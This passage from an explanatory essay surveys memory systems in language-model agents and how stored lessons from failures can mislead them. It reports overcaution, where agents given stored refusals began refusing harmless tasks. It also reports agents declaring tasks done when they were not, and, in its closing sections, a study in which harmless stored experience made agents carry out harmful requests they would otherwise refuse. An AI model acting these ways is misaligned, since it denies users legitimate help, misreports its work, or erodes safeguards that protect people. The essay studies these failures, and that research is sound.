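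HACKER also retried a task straight after a failure, but it kept the resulting critic permanently. Reflexion's notes can be much shorter-lived. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version whose memory holds at most three notes, so once it is full, each new note replaces the oldest. A note in such a memory could hardly become a lasting dislike, because three more failures would erase it.

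### How Memento chooses a case

In *Memento*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out to revive case-based reasoning. Their agent answers research questions using web searches and other tools. One language model plans the work and another carries it out. When a task ends, the agent stores a case, whether the plan succeeded or failed. Each case consists of the task (the state *s*), the plan (the action *a*), and a reward *r*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

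This formula describes how the agent behaves:

π(a | s, M) = Σ<sub>c ∈ M</sub> μ(c | s, M) × p<sub>LLM</sub>(a | s, c)

Here *M* is the memory and *c* is a case in it. μ is the probability that the agent retrieves that case, and p<sub>LLM</sub> is the probability that the language model chooses action *a* after reading it. The overall probability of the action, π, is the sum of μ × p<sub>LLM</sub> over all cases in *M*.

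Suppose the memory holds two cases, and the agent retrieves the first case 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. The model plans a web search 90 per cent of the time after reading the first case and 30 per cent after reading the second. The probability that it plans a web search is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78 per cent.

Since the language model doesn't change, the agent improves by adding cases and by learning a better μ. Zhou and colleagues show that the best retrieval rule is:

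μ*(c | s, M) = exp(Q*(s, M, c)/α) / Σ<sub>c′ ∈ M</sub> exp(Q*(s, M, c′)/α)

*Q\** is the value of retrieving a case in the current situation, and α controls how evenly the agent spreads its choices. If two cases have values of 0.8 and 0.4, the agent picks the higher-valued one 88 per cent of the time when α is 0.2 and 60 per cent when α is 1.

The learned version they tested is simpler. A small neural network estimates the probability that a plan will succeed if the planner has read a particular case. It learns from the results of earlier retrievals, and the agent retrieves the few cases with the highest estimates.

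A failed plan can get a high estimate because reading about it may help the planner avoid the same mistake. The estimate therefore measures how useful a case is to read, not how bad its outcome was. It changes with experience and persists across tasks, but the agent adjusts it only to succeed at the tasks it is given, so it counts as part of a strategy on the check for object.

Case memory raised Memento's scores by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on tasks outside the set it had learned from. Memento may still run into the utility problem as its memory grows. Zhou and colleagues criticize other systems for adding cases without selection, but Stocker (2026), in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, points out that Memento also keeps every case.

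### Lessons without a causal model

CHEF used its simulator's rules to trace why the broccoli was soggy, and those rules supplied the conditions for its failure predictor. Memento has a record of a plan and a mark showing that the plan failed, but no such rules for tracing the cause.

The newer agents differ from the older programs mainly in having to guess which actions caused a failure. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* that a single mark for a whole run doesn't show which of its many actions caused the result. Any method that draws a lesson from the run has to guess which actions mattered and in what circumstances. In Reflexion, the model guesses immediately, when it writes its critique. Memento stores the failed plan unchanged, and the planner interprets it later.

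*Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closer to HACKER's library of bugs. The system searches the log of a finished task for known types of failure, such as timeouts, endless loops, blank output and data in the wrong format, and writes a rule for each type it finds. After a formatting failure, for example, the rule might be to recheck the format of each field. HACKER went further by using its facts about blocks to find the missing condition.

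The system stores these rules as "System Prompt Constraints", in ordinary language that other agents can read. An agent may therefore follow a rule that came from another agent's failure.

| System | What it stores after a failure | Where the lesson's conditions come from | When the lesson acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHEF | A repaired recipe, a failure predictor and sometimes a critic | The simulator's causal rules | When all the predictor's features are present |
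| Reflexion | A written critique | The language model's reading of the attempt | On later attempts, while the note remains in memory |
| Memento | The task, the failed plan and a reward of 0 | Later results, which show where the case is useful | When the case has one of the highest estimates |
| Ma and colleagues' system | A rule about a type of error | A match with a known type of failure | When the system retrieves the rule for a new task |

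Language-model agents have a large advantage over CHEF because they can learn from a failure on a website that nobody has modelled, whereas CHEF could learn nothing about a food unless Hammond had written rules for it. The language model has also been trained on a lot of information about the world, so the cause it proposes may well be right. But CHEF's explanations were correct by construction in its simulated kitchen, and a written critique has no such guarantee.

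### When a stored lesson leads an agent astray

Lee and colleagues studied what happens when these guesses are wrong. They compared five ways of giving the same agent a memory, including their own system, WikiTrace. They found 355 runs in which the agent, when given a memory, failed a task it had solved in all three of its runs without one.

A second language model judged the cause of each failure by comparing the failed run with a successful one and looking for the first difference that led to the failure. It could attribute a failure to a stored item only if the agent's reasoning referred to the item, or if the agent followed the item's steps where the successful run did something else.

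| Judge's finding | Failures |
|---|---|
| The item was wrong | 70 |
| The item was sound, but the agent used it outside its scope | 41 |
| The item was sound and applied to the task, but the agent misused it | 45 |
| The item was sound, but the memory held a better one | 28 |
| No link to a stored item | 171 |

The first four rows add up to 184 failures, or 52 per cent. One wrong item concerned tasks in which the agent has to look at an object under a lamp. According to the stored rule, the task was complete once the lamp was on and the object was beside it or in the agent's hand, but the agent has to be holding the object. In one of the runs the rule was based on, the lamp had been on for several turns with a pencil beside it, and the task ended only when the agent picked up the pencil. A later agent followed the rule, left a vase on the desk and declared the task done.

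In a simulated set of phone apps, an agent failed a task because it applied a stored lesson to the wrong kind of request. The lesson was to reply by text when a contact asks for information. The agent then had to carry out a request from someone called Ronald, who wanted an Amazon order and a payment request but no reply. It cited the lesson and texted him a confirmation anyway. An observer might mistake this error for a liking for polite messages.

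These figures cover lessons from successes as well as failures. Two of the five systems learned only from successful runs, including ExpeL, which wrote the rule about the lamp. The form of the lesson may also matter. The judge attributed 31 of 101 failures to a wrong item with ExpeL, which stores free-form rules, and 2 of 68 with Agent Workflow Memory, which stores procedures from successful runs.

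### Linking a lesson to its source

WikiTrace links each lesson to a summary of why the original run succeeded or failed, and to the complete record of that run. The agent receives all the lessons at the start of a task. It is told to open the source if a lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and whenever an action fails.

In a crafting game, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. One agent opened the record of the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and completed the task. Another agent with the same lessons but no records followed the wrong lesson and failed.

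The traveller could make this kind of correction if he still had a record of the reason for his rule. WikiTrace, however, keeps a full account of what happened, and the stored reason is only the language model's interpretation. DERSNLP+EBL attached a reason derived from its own planning rules.

Lee and colleagues compared WikiTrace with an agent that had the same lessons without the sources. They define *regression* as how often an agent with memory fails a task that it solves in at least two of three runs without memory. Regression was 6.5 per cent with the lessons alone and 4.5 per cent with WikiTrace. Of the 649 qualifying tasks, the agent failed an average of 39 per trial with the lessons alone and 26 with WikiTrace.

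The most important comparison is with an agent that had no memory. Lee and colleagues ran it three more times, and it failed 9.7 per cent of the tasks it usually solved. Nothing had changed between the two sets of runs, so these failures came from ordinary variation. An agent that solves a task in two of three runs can easily fail it on the fourth.

The agent failed these tasks less often with either kind of memory than with none, so memory helped on balance, and WikiTrace helped more. The 6.5 per cent therefore does not measure harm done by memory, although Lee and colleagues describe the fall from 6.5 to 4.5 per cent as a reduction in "memory-induced degradation". Particular lessons may still have caused failures, but the benefits of other lessons would have offset them in the average.

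Chance also affects the 355 failures, but less, because the agent had solved those tasks three times out of three. An agent that succeeds at a task 90 per cent of the time has a 73 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row, and still has a 10 per cent chance of failing the next run. Many of the 171 failures with no link to memory may be due to chance, and so may some of the other 184, since an agent can follow a bad lesson and fail for another reason. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's labels reflect the agent's stated reasoning, which may differ from what caused the result. A more direct test would be to remove the blamed memory item and rerun the task several times.

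The comparison between 4.5 and 6.5 per cent is fairer because both agents had the same lessons, but only the WikiTrace agent was instructed to check them. In the three text-based simulations, it scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the other agent even in runs where it opened no source, and it reported using 19 to 28 per cent fewer lessons. Some of the improvement may have come from treating the lessons more sceptically. Testing an agent with the instructions but no records would help separate this effect from that of the records.

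Lee and colleagues also tested lessons from failed runs separately, on the crafting game and a set of simulated science experiments. These lessons improved scores more than lessons from successful runs did, though they also gave the agent more opportunities to draw the wrong conclusion. Using both kinds worked best. Without links to their sources, lessons from failed runs produced the most regression, at 9.3 and 9.4 per cent. WikiTrace reduced this to 7.1 and 8.9 per cent.

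### Conditions that the agent retrieves but does not apply

CHEF activated a failure memory only when every marker had reached it, so the program could not retrieve a condition and then overlook it. In a language-model agent, the condition is a phrase that the model has to read and apply correctly.

Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four memory systems in *MemFail* on invented facts about people and pets. Many of these facts resembled failure lessons in form, though not in content, because they described someone doing something only under a certain condition. One character, Thorne, builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The memory system kept the clockwork figures and a chart of his motivation but lost the threshold of 8. When asked whether Thorne would start building at 5 out of 10, the model said he probably wouldn't begin a full new build but might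 tinker.

In other cases, Garg and colleagues judged that the model had retrieved the right condition but failed to use it. In one, a terrier named Nacho performs a barking routine only on an upstairs balcony. The model retrieved memories that mentioned the balcony, but when asked about Nacho sitting downstairs, it predicted that he would probably perform and might run upstairs first. In another, Eldra makes bookmarks from pressed leaves in autumn. When asked whether she would make them in March, the model answered "maybe" and speculated about leftover bookmarks.

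A third example is less convincing. A man called Marek gives a carved coin only to friends of at least seven years. The model retrieved this threshold, but when a friend of eight years asked whether he would get one, it answered "Probably — but not guaranteed". Garg and colleagues count this as an error, but the original fact rules out newer friends without promising a coin to every older one. Nacho's case is also less clear than it looks, because the retrieved memory had the weaker "usually" in place of "only".

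Garg and colleagues found that these reasoning failures were rare on most of their tasks. In the harder test of conditional facts, the memory systems failed mainly because they lost or changed details when they condensed the original text. For this kind of memory, then, a lesson is more likely to lose its condition when the system stores it than when the model reads it. For example, an agent that receives only "Thorne builds clockwork figures" can't recover the missing number by reasoning.

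### Harmless experience and harmful requests

Losing a condition can have more serious effects than an unwanted text message. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents gain experience from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated home. They then gave the agents harmful requests and measured the *attack success rate*, the percentage of these requests on which the agent behaved unsafely.

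In the main comparison, the agents used a fixed memory of workflows from earlier tasks. The rate rose by 1.8 to 14 percentage points for all seven language models on all three sets of harmful requests. On one set of web requests, it rose from 37 to 50 per cent for GPT-4o and from 17 to 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A longer prompt can also affect a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. In this test, the agents' memories grew as they worked. GPT-4o's rate on the web requests was 37 per cent without experience, 51 per cent with it and 38 per cent with the extra instructions, so the increase came from the memory's contents. Retrieving more items also made the agents less safe, even though each item was harmless.

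Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to a bias towards action. The stored items describe how to complete tasks, because completing the task was the right thing to do in every earlier case. They don't frame their results as a question of whether a lesson has lost its scope or the agent has acquired a new preference, but most of the evidence points to lost scope.

They examined the cases in which stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Many involved ordinary procedures that become dangerous in another setting, such as lighting a fire in a home. The procedures didn't include warnings about where not to use them, because the question had never come up. In other cases, the experience only helped the agent format its output correctly, which let it complete a task it had previously failed because of a formatting problem. These formatting cases made up 18 to 39 per cent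 of the total on the household requests, depending on the model. In them the agent had become more capable, and there is no need to suppose that its preferences had changed.

Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the agents' memories. When this experience included refusals, the agents were safer but completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they began refusing some of those too. When it contained only harmful tasks that an agent had carried out, the agents became less safe. They seem to extend whatever kind of response they find in memory to requests where it doesn't belong. These results are also hard to explain as a growing preference for harmful tasks.

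On two of the four checks, though, the effect resembles a standing preference more than anything CHEF learned. Its trigger is wide, because harmless experience made the agents more willing to act on many kinds of harmful request. It also overrides refusals that the same models would otherwise have made. The test with extra instructions can't show whether the memory holds a preference or a misplaced procedure, because taking away the memory would remove either one.

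A better test would keep the memory but add a note to each stored procedure saying that the original request was harmless and that the agent should judge any new request separately. If the agents went back to refusing as often as before, the problem would have been that the procedures didn't say when they applied. If the agents stayed just as ready to act, the experience would have produced something closer to a general preference for doing whatever they are asked.
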